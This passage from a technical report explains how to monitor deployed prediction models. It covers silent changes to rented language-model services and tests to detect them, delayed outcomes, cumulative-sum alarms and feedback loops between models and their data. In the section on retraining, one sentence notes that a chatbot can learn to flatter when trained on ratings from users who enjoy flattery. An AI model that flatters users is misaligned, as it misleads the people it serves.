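*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds the data-preparation software and its dependencies to the things to watch. It recommends locking the model version for each release and reassessing performance claims whenever someone changes how an input is recorded or converted.

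A notice helps only if it reaches someone who knows the model depends on what is changing. Google publicly announced the search features that critics later suspected of distorting Flu Trends, so those changes were not secret. The inventory should therefore name a person on each side who is responsible for passing on such notices.

Statistical monitoring is useful when no one gives notice of a change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, used monitoring that did not require outcome data. The monitoring detected shifts due to changes in laboratory tests, admission sources and patient characteristics.

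Fixed test inputs can distinguish a change in the system from a change in the patients. The team stores a hundred records with their outputs, runs the records through the whole system every night, and compares the new outputs with the stored ones. Because the records never change, a different output from a deterministic system means that the system has changed.

### Undisclosed changes in language-model services

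Many organisations now rent a language model over the internet. The provider can replace or adjust it at any time, which makes it an upstream system that the customer cannot inspect.

The simplest protection is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider can switch to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers. All offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. The general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

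Change notices were also incomplete. Eight of the nine developers kept a public change log, but these logs recorded new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behaved. Only two developers explicitly marked changes relevant to safety.

Pinning has limits too. Providers retire old versions, and they may change the system behind a fixed name, for example by altering a safety filter or storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only one disclosed the numerical precision of each model. Another, Replicate, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that the version has not changed.

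Customers can also test for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities behind a model's words, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and comparing answers word for word works poorly. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request.

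The test has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same later, to get a second set of N replies.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that reply.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each set, and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets:

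   S = (1/k) Σ |a₁ − a₂|,

   where a₁ and a₂ are a token's two averages and k is the number of tokens.
5. Pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.004 and the service has probably changed. The random splits are necessary because the log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same. Some of this fluctuation occurs because the provider's computers process each request alongside other customers' requests.

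At one request an hour, the new test would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for the two existing methods that the researchers tested. In experiments on five small models, the new test could detect a single step of additional training.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce over 200 false alarms a day, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss many of the subtle changes that the test detected in the laboratory.

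Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints. All but three involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Two providers did not reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

The test works only where a service returns log-probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for these services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the tokens the model outputs. The method sets the model to choose its most likely token every time and looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, so that the answer still varies. Even a small change to the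 model tends to break the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then return later and ask each prompt three more times. If the model hasn't changed and each prompt has two equally likely answers, a prompt has a 1 in 4 chance of producing the same answer all three times, and the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 1,000.

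Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider, which had redirected requests for one model to another, and this was better confirmation than any of the 37 earlier alarms received.

The tied prompts suit one model, so a customer may have to find new ones after the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. If the model's weights are public, a customer can also run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes. This can reveal that a service was running the wrong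 model from the start, which comparing the service with its own past answers cannot.

An alarm from any of these tests shows that something changed, but the cause might be a weaker model, a better one or new hardware. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team recorded one case in which the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts text into tokens. The tests can also miss changes, because a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token.

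After an alarm, customers therefore have to test the service on their own work. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends separate tests for each kind of risk and a rule that blocks an update if it fails any of them. In the paper's trials on several model versions, such tests revealed performance losses that an overall score had hidden. The hospital that summarises doctors' notes could run the service on 50 old notes that mention a drug allergy and count how many summaries still include the allergy.

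## Track errors when true outcomes arrive late, and set alarms

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between a prediction and its recorded outcome the blind period. For US flu, it lasts one to two weeks, or longer if the team waits for CDC's revisions. Payment fraud emerges when customers notice charges they did not make, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model. For a model that predicts long-term illness, the wait can be years.

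Lafrance and colleagues measured how this delay affected an alarm in their simulation of mental health treatment, in which the model's precision fell over 20 steps, or about five weeks. They set the alarm to sound when precision was more than five points below its starting value. It first sounded at step 6 when outcomes were immediate, and at step 10 when they were a week late. It never sounded when outcomes were a month late, because the simulation ended before any outcomes from the bad period had arrived.

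### Early outcomes are not typical

Bad outcomes can often be confirmed sooner than good ones. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients on 1 March, and its model correctly predicts that 100 of them will return within 30 days. By 11 March, 50 have returned, but the hospital cannot yet confirm that anyone has stayed out for 30 days. If the team scores only the patients whose outcomes are known, the readmission rate is 100%, and the model seems to have predicted far too few readmissions. If the team counts everyone else as not readmitted, the rate is 5%, and the model seems to have predicted twice as many readmissions as occurred.

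The simplest remedy is to wait until 30 days have passed since every patient in the group was discharged. A faster one is to compare the group with earlier groups at the same number of days after discharge. If half of all 30-day readmissions usually happen by day 10, then 50 readmissions by day 10 imply about 100 by day 30. Solozobov warns that this method fails when the speed of reporting changes. Suppose a bank's customers used to report half of all frauds within ten days, and a new button in the app raises that to three-quarters. A month with 1,000 frauds now produces 750 early reports instead of 500, and a bank still assuming that half are reported early would estimate 1,500 frauds.

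Some outcomes never arrive. A patient may move away or return to a different hospital, and a payment that the model blocks has no outcome. The team should at least calculate how much the missing cases could change the measured rate. If 80 of 1,000 patients returned, 870 did not and 50 are untraceable, the true rate is between 8% and 13%. A prediction of 10% could be too high or too low, and the team can find out which only by tracing some of the 50. It should choose those patients at random, because the ones who are easiest to reach may be the healthiest.

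### Substitutes for the outcome

The most trustworthy substitute for late outcomes is expert review of a random sample of recent cases. For example, a bank can phone 100 randomly chosen customers and ask whether they made a payment. If staff choose cases that look suspicious instead, they measure the error rate only on suspicious cases. Expert review works only for outcomes that already exist. A cardiologist can judge whether patients' predicted five-year stroke risks look reasonable, but cannot tell which patients will have a stroke.

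Early proxies are events that tend to accompany errors, such as complaints or staff overriding the model. They are easy to collect, but Solozobov notes that they lag by days or weeks and can also change because of a new policy or a staff shortage. A shift in the model's own predictions is visible immediately, but Naveed and colleagues point out that it does not prove that accuracy has fallen. A team should check any proxy against true outcomes as they arrive, and drop it if it did not change when accuracy did.

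A language model can sometimes extract outcomes from written reports. A discharge letter may describe a complication months before it appears in a hospital's coded records, and a language model can read thousands of letters. But its reading errors then distort the measured accuracy of the model under review. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct machine-made labels with a few true ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is

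estimated error = machine-labelled error + (true error in the sample − machine-labelled error in the sample).

Suppose a language model reads 1,500 letters and finds that a risk model was wrong in 12% of cases. Doctors then read another 100 letters chosen at random and find 15 errors, while the language model finds only 11 in the same letters. The language model's error rate for the risk model is therefore 4 percentage points too low in this sample, and adding 4 points to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. A poor language model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it.

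Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering exam questions that became harder after step 200. At each step, their monitor received one true answer and 15 answers from another language model. The error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true answers did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the machine-made answers, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 450. In a test on images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and the method using only true labels at about step 800, while a method with no true labels never raised one.

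The machine-made labels reduced the number of true answers needed by between 30 and 80 out of 530, a useful but modest improvement. All the alarms were slow, partly because the monitor averages errors over the whole period since launch, so a long period of good performance hides a recent decline. The standard settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

### Why a model's confidence cannot reveal concept drift

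The cheapest substitute uses no outcomes at all. If a model is well calibrated, a team can estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence. Suppose a clinic's flu model sees 1,000 patients. It gives 400 with fever and cough an 80% chance of flu and predicts flu for them. It gives the other 600 a 10% chance and predicts no flu. The estimated accuracy is

(400 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 86%.

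This method can handle input drift. If 700 of the next 1,000 patients have fever and cough, the estimate falls to 83%, which is correct as long as the probabilities still hold.

Now suppose a new virus with the same symptoms largely replaces flu. There are again 400 patients with fever and cough, but only 40% of them have flu. The true accuracy is

(400 × 0.40 + 600 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 70%.

The model still receives the same symptoms and reports the same probabilities, so the estimate is still 86%. The method assumes that the model is calibrated, but after concept drift it no longer is. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic just when a team most needs them.

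Solozobov also used a public dataset of 590,540 online purchases to test three monitors that need no outcomes. The monitors tracked the fraud model's scores, inputs and confidence, and Solozobov merged their results with the age and completeness of the outcome data into a combined score. Adding noise to the inputs lowered the combined score in all five 30-day periods. Relabelling a growing share of frauds as legitimate, with the inputs untouched, did not change it in any period, which was certain because the monitors never use outcomes.

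The perfect record with noisy inputs depends on a comparison that no working team could make. Solozobov counted a detection when the score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same purchases without noise. Even without noise, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five periods, mostly because the outcome data grew older and less complete.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

Once outcomes start to arrive, the team needs a rule for when errors are bad enough to act on. A limit on each week's error catches sudden failures but misses a small, lasting one. The cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. The team first converts each period's error to a standard scale:

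z_t = (error in period t − usual average error) / usual standard deviation.

The usual values come from a period when the model was performing acceptably. The team then calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

starting from S = 0, and sounds the alarm when S exceeds h. Subtracting k pulls the sum down while the model performs normally. The zero limit prevents a long run of good results from offsetting later bad ones. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the team wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

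Suppose a flu model's error, estimate minus truth, usually averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, eight invented weeks might look like this:

| Week | Error (points) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
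| 8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single error is more than two standard deviations from normal, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off. The sum also gives an estimate of when the trouble began, which is the first period after S was last zero, here week 3.

After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, z averages 1, so S gains about 0.5 per period and needs about ten periods to pass 5. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), a software manual, gives precise averages for k = 0.5, assuming independent, bell-shaped errors:

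| h | Periods between false alarms | Periods to detect a shift of 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

With h = 5, a false alarm comes about every 930 periods, which is 18 years for a weekly check but only 39 days for an hourly one. These figures are for a sum that detects only increases. Adding a second sum to detect decreases halves the interval to 465 periods.

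An alarm that sounds when a single value is three standard deviations from normal takes about 44 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. It detects a shift of three standard deviations in 2.0 periods, slightly faster than the cumulative sum, which takes 2.6. For this reason, according to the chapter, people often run both.

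### What the alarm could have done for Google Flu Trends

Google's run of overestimates, 100 in 108 weeks, began on 21 August 2011. The larger the shift was relative to Google's usual errors, the sooner a cumulative-sum alarm would have sounded. The shift can be roughly estimated from the figures of Yang and colleagues, in which Google's errors averaged about 0.33 points in size in 2010–11 and 0.44 in 2011–12. If the earlier errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation was about 0.41. Nearly all the later errors were overestimates, so the bias was close to 0.44 points, or about one standard deviation.

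The alarm would then have needed about ten weeks of data and, with a two-week reporting lag, would have sounded after about 12 weeks, in mid-November 2011. Google's largest errors came more than a year later.

That is an average and a best case. Flu prediction errors are larger in winter than in summer, so the team would have had to divide each error by the usual standard deviation for that time of year. Otherwise, the first bad winter week could have set off the alarm. The calculation also assumes that each week's error is independent of the previous week's, which was not true of Google's errors.

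### Errors that carry over from week to week

Whatever makes a forecast too high this week, such as a burst of news, may still be there next week. This persistence, called autocorrelation, causes false alarms because the sum counts one temporary disturbance several times. In an example from Bourazas, settings that should produce a false alarm every 200 periods produce one every 38 periods when the autocorrelation is 0.5.

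The standard remedy is to apply the alarm to the part of each error that the previous error did not predict. If e_t is the error minus its usual average, and φ is the autocorrelation, the team calculates

r_t = e_t − φ × e_{t−1}.

If φ = 0.5 and two successive errors are 0.4 and 0.5 points, the unpredicted part of the second error is r = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 points. The team estimates φ from the same good period as the other usual values, then divides r by its standard deviation to get z.

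This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because a lasting shift is also partly predictable from week to week. When φ is 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the errors becomes a shift of only 0.58 standard deviations in the unpredicted parts. By an approximation from Bourazas, the alarm with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then takes about 28 periods to detect the shift instead of 10. For Google, adding the two-week lag puts the alarm in mid-March 2012, still nine months before the worst errors began.

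If φ were 0.8, the delay would be about 86 weeks, and the alarm would probably not have sounded until the huge errors of the following winter. The team could reduce the delay to about 55 weeks by setting k to half the smaller shift and raising h to keep the same false-alarm rate. Google's weekly errors from before August 2011 would show which case is closer to the truth.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

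Some teams run an ordinary significance test each week and act whenever the p-value is below 5%. That 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test planned in advance. With 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If a team instead tests all the data collected so far each time, the chance is about 19% after ten tests, and a team that keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm.

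Sequentially valid tests limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is to make an imaginary bet against the model. Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%, and experts review random cases one at a time. The team starts with $1. Its money doubles each time the model is wrong and shrinks to 8/9 of its value each time the model is right. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because

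0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1.

If the error rate is lower, the team loses money on average. Either way, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check after every case and sound the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

This test is very slow to detect a decline after a long good record, because the money dwindles to almost nothing while the model performs well. The team can fix this by topping the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that, which is equivalent to a cumulative sum of the logarithms. False alarms will then eventually occur, so the team has to set a threshold much higher than $20 to keep them rare.

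### How much expert review an alarm needs

The same bet shows how many cases experts must review. If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of

0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9) = 0.044

per case. Reaching $20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm needs about 67 cases. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, with the bet adjusted to suit each one. It assumes that the model is already failing when the review begins, and actual numbers would vary and be slightly higher on average.

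| True error rate (permitted: 10%) | Cases to review | Time at 10 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 67 | 7 weeks |
| 15% | 245 | 6 months |
| 12% | 1,400 | Nearly 3 years |

Detecting a rise in the error rate that is half as large takes roughly four times as many reviews. A team that can do only ten reviews a week should not promise to detect a rise from 10% to 12%.

An alarm of this kind sounds only when there is strong evidence of harm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that instead requires evidence that the error rate is acceptable. The controller reviews a random sample from a recent window and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that sample. The model keeps working normally only while this upper limit is below the permitted rate. Otherwise, the controller hands cases to people and may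 take stronger steps, such as retraining.

The two approaches can lead to opposite actions from the same data. Suppose the permitted error rate is 20% and experts find 5 errors in 50 cases, or 10%. For a single check at 95% confidence, a standard margin is √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of cases. With 50 cases the margin is 17 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 27%. An alarm that sounds only when the data show the rate is above 20% would stay silent, while a controller that uses the model only when the data show the rate is below 20% would hand the cases to people. If the observed rate stayed at 10%, the controller would need about 150 reviewed cases to resume normal use, and somewhat more if it checked repeatedly. The controller suits a model whose mistakes could kill someone, if enough people are available to take over.

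Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no periods of undetected unsafe operation in tests on tissue images, pictures in different styles and artificial data. They replayed recorded datasets with a delay and, like Zhang's team and Solozobov, did not use a live system. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, found the same weakness in a review of 44 studies. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic conditions.

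### Watching subgroups

An alarm on the overall error rate can miss a serious failure in a small group. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients need an interpreter, and the model's error rate for them doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A random sample of 100 patients would include about five from the group, which is far too few to detect the increase.

The team can instead sample at random within each group, as Lamaakal and colleagues suggest. It might review 50 patients who need an interpreter and 50 who do not, then weight each group's error rate by its real share of patients, here 5% and 95%. If the error rates are 20% and 10%, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%. The estimate for patients who need an interpreter is now based on 50 cases instead of five, but the overall estimate is slightly less precise.

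Each extra group also needs its own alarm. With 20 independent groups and h = 5, a weekly check gives a false alarm about every 47 weeks, compared with every 18 years for a single group. Raising h to 6 lengthens the interval for the 20 groups to about 128 weeks but adds two weeks to the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. For very small groups, the team can update the sum after every 50 cases rather than every week, so that the result does not depend on a handful of patients.

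### The price of missed and false alarms

The choice of h depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a day of undetected errors. For a daily check, the expected cost per year is

The yearly cost of an alarm setting is (365 / days between false alarms) × cost of a false alarm + shifts per year × days to detect × cost of a bad day.

Suppose each false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time, and one real shift of one standard deviation occurs each year. With h = 4, there are about 1.09 false alarms a year, costing $5,440, and detection takes 8.4 days. With h = 5, false alarms cost $1,960 a year, and detection takes 10.4 days. So h = 4 is cheaper than h = 5 only if each day of undetected shift costs more than about $1,740. If each such day costs less than about $630, h = 6 is cheaper than either.

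False alarms waste less effort if the first response is simple. The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* mentions two such responses: switching to a fallback and warning the people who use the predictions. It treats the choice of what to repair as a separate question, so a lengthy investigation can wait until someone has confirmed the alarm.

The reporting lag may matter more than the setting of h. A two-week lag adds 14 bad days to every real shift, while lowering h from 6 to 4 removes only four. If a bad day costs $1,000, expert reviews that cut the lag to four days would save $10,000 per shift, so they would be worthwhile if they cost less than that.

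## Detect feedback between a model and its own data

An error alarm, which compares predictions with outcomes, can mislead if the predictions have changed those outcomes. Hospitals often use models to change outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

### Four feedback loops

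In the most familiar loop, a prediction leads someone to act, and the action changes the outcome. Doctors in the UK use the QRISK3 score to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and they may prescribe statins if it is high. If the statins work, the prediction is self-defeating, because fewer of these patients fall ill than predicted. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

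In another loop, predictions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose a test flags 100 of 1,000 people for a disease. Fifty of them have it, and so do 50 of the other 900, so the test detects half of all cases. Doctors take a biopsy from everyone the test flagged but from only a random tenth of the rest. They find 50 cases in the first group and about 5 in the second, so the test appears to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Statisticians call this verification bias. The doctors can correct it by counting each of the 5 cases ten times, because each had a one in ten chance of being found. A bank that rejects every applicant above a certain risk can't make this correction, because it never observes whether any of them would have repaid.

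Published estimates can change public behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service whose fastest route becomes congested because many drivers follow its advice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast could make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecaster can sometimes account for the public's reaction and still be right. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses 0.2 points for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. Publishing a forecast of 60% would reduce the candidate's vote to 58%, whereas a forecast of about 58.3% would come true.

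News coverage probably inflated flu searches in 2012–13. That coverage came from outside the model, so it was part of a feedback loop only to the extent that people searched because they had heard about Google's own estimate.

The last loop occurs when developers retrain a model on data that it has already shaped. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this would affect QRISK3. Patients with high scores take statins and have fewer heart attacks, so a model fitted to their records would underestimate the risk for similar untreated patients. Similarly, a chatbot can learn to flatter if its developer trains it on ratings from users who enjoy flattery.

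### How retraining can undo a successful model

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk of stroke without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The team retrains the model on each group's records before using it on the next 1,000 similar patients.

| Version | Fitted to | Predicted strokes | Treated? | Actual strokes | What the monitor reports |
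|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated patients | 400 | Yes | 200 | Predictions twice too high |
| 2 | Version 1's patients | 200 | No | 400 | Predictions half what they should be |
| 3 | Version 2's patients | 400 | Yes | 200 | Predictions twice too high |

Version 1 correctly predicted the risk without treatment, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat. The monitor compared that prediction with the risk after treatment. After the team's mistaken correction, version 2 flagged nobody, and 200 more people had strokes. Each later version repeats one of these two errors.

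Perdomo and colleagues give a simplified version of this problem, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### Why a stable model may not be a good one

Write D(θ) for the data that arise when people use a model with settings θ. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average error on the current model's data:

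θ_{next} = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ_{now}).

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes. For a single predicted probability scored by squared error, the second condition means that raising the prediction by one point always changes the actual risk by less than one point. A treatment threshold violates this condition. In the stroke example, raising a prediction from 29.9% to 30.1% halves the patient's risk.

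Even when retraining does converge, the result can be bad for patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors give treatment in proportion to the predicted risk, reaching full strength at a prediction of 60%. Then

actual risk = 50% − 40% × (predicted risk / 60%).

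The first model correctly predicts a 50% risk without treatment, and treatment lowers the risk to 17%. The next model therefore predicts 17%, the patient gets little treatment, and the risk rises to 39%. The next predictions are 39%, 24%, 34% and 27%, and they eventually settle at 30%. At that point the patient receives half-strength treatment and has a 30% risk, so the monitor shows perfect calibration. Yet full treatment would have cut the risk to 10%, and the doctor is treating someone whose untreated risk is 50% as if that risk were 30%.

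A stable model can also be a poor predictor. Perdomo describes a case where the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a mean squared error of about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. A forecaster who always announces 0% has an error of only 0.01, because the event then almost never happens. The example shows that calibration alone is too weak a goal, even though Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, including when there are thresholds like this one.

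### Harmful predictions that come true

A self-fulfilling prediction can hurt people while the model's scores improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these patients would have benefited most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

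With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the result might be:

| Six-month survival | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 60% | 40% |
| Actual, when everyone had radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Actual, with the model in use | 60% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

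A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But the team might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 20%, doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The new model would be calibrated and stable, but patients would still die because doctors relied on its predictions to withhold treatment.

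The c-statistic can also fall because a model is helping. In the stroke example, suppose the unflagged patients have a 20% risk and treatment lowers the flagged patients' risk to 20% as well. The model's ranking then no longer predicts who will have a stroke. If a team withdrew the model because its c-statistic had fallen, the strokes it had helped prevent would start occurring again.

To interpret a change in the c-statistic, a team needs to know what doctors did before the model arrived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic:

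| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the c-statistic rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a diagnostic tool. But the study's simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models with ordinary treatment effects, and some of these models raised the c-statistic by more than 0.1.

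They also prove that if a model is calibrated on both the old data and the data after launch, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed the treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. Good calibration after launch therefore doesn't show that a clinical model is worth using. The team also has to track who receives treatment and how each group of patients fares. Comparing results before and after launch helps, but other changes in care can distort the comparison. A more reliable test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

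### Signs of a loop in the records

When treatment depends on whether a score passes a threshold, the outcome rate changes abruptly at that threshold. In the stroke example, we would expect about 30% of patients who score just below 30% to have a stroke, but only about 15% of those who score just above it. Ordinary drift would rarely produce a drop at exactly that score. With 500 patients on each side, a gap of 15 percentage points is nearly six standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The drop will be smaller or absent if doctors weigh the score alongside other factors.

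The team can also compare cases where staff saw the prediction with cases where they did not, for example during a software outage. If the model overestimates risk only when staff saw its output, their response is probably the cause. An outage allows a fairer comparison than predictions that staff chose to ignore, because staff may have had good reasons for ignoring them.

### Monitoring untreated patients

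Scoring a model only on untreated patients, to remove the effect of treatment, can give misleading results, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) explains. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predictions, so their average error is a poor guide to the model's error on everyone else. The mix of untreated patients also changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less, which can set off a false alarm or hide a real decline.

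The researchers' solution is to check the model separately at each level of predicted risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for instance, do 30% of the untreated ones have the event? This check is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **No hidden reasons for treatment.** Among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, those who got treatment would have fared the same without it as those who did not. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
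- **A constant bias.** Doctors may use information that nobody records, but it must distort the untreated group by the same amount over time. If patients with a 30% prediction have a true risk of 30%, but the untreated ones have a risk of 25% because doctors spot and treat the sickest, the bias is 5 points. If the untreated group's risk later rises to 35%, the true risk has risen to 40%.

The team cannot verify either assumption from its ordinary records. In the worst simulated case, the bias and the model's accuracy changed at the same time, and the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

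Doctors' trust in the model also affects how quickly monitoring detects a problem. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This greatly delayed the alarm when the model's errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, because few such patients remained untreated, but it made little difference when the errors were spread evenly across high and low risks.

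Retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change in the data. After a small change, fewer than half the simulations produced an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. In those cases, the absence of an alarm is a good result if the repair is real. To avoid bias, Feng and colleagues use separate records for retraining and monitoring.

They tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had altered how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were. The records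 cannot show which change was responsible. They then retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the records for retraining and 60% for monitoring, and found no further loss of calibration. Doctors had never used this model, so the trial tested whether the method works when patients are treated, but not whether it works when doctors respond to the model's predictions.

### Choosing what to monitor

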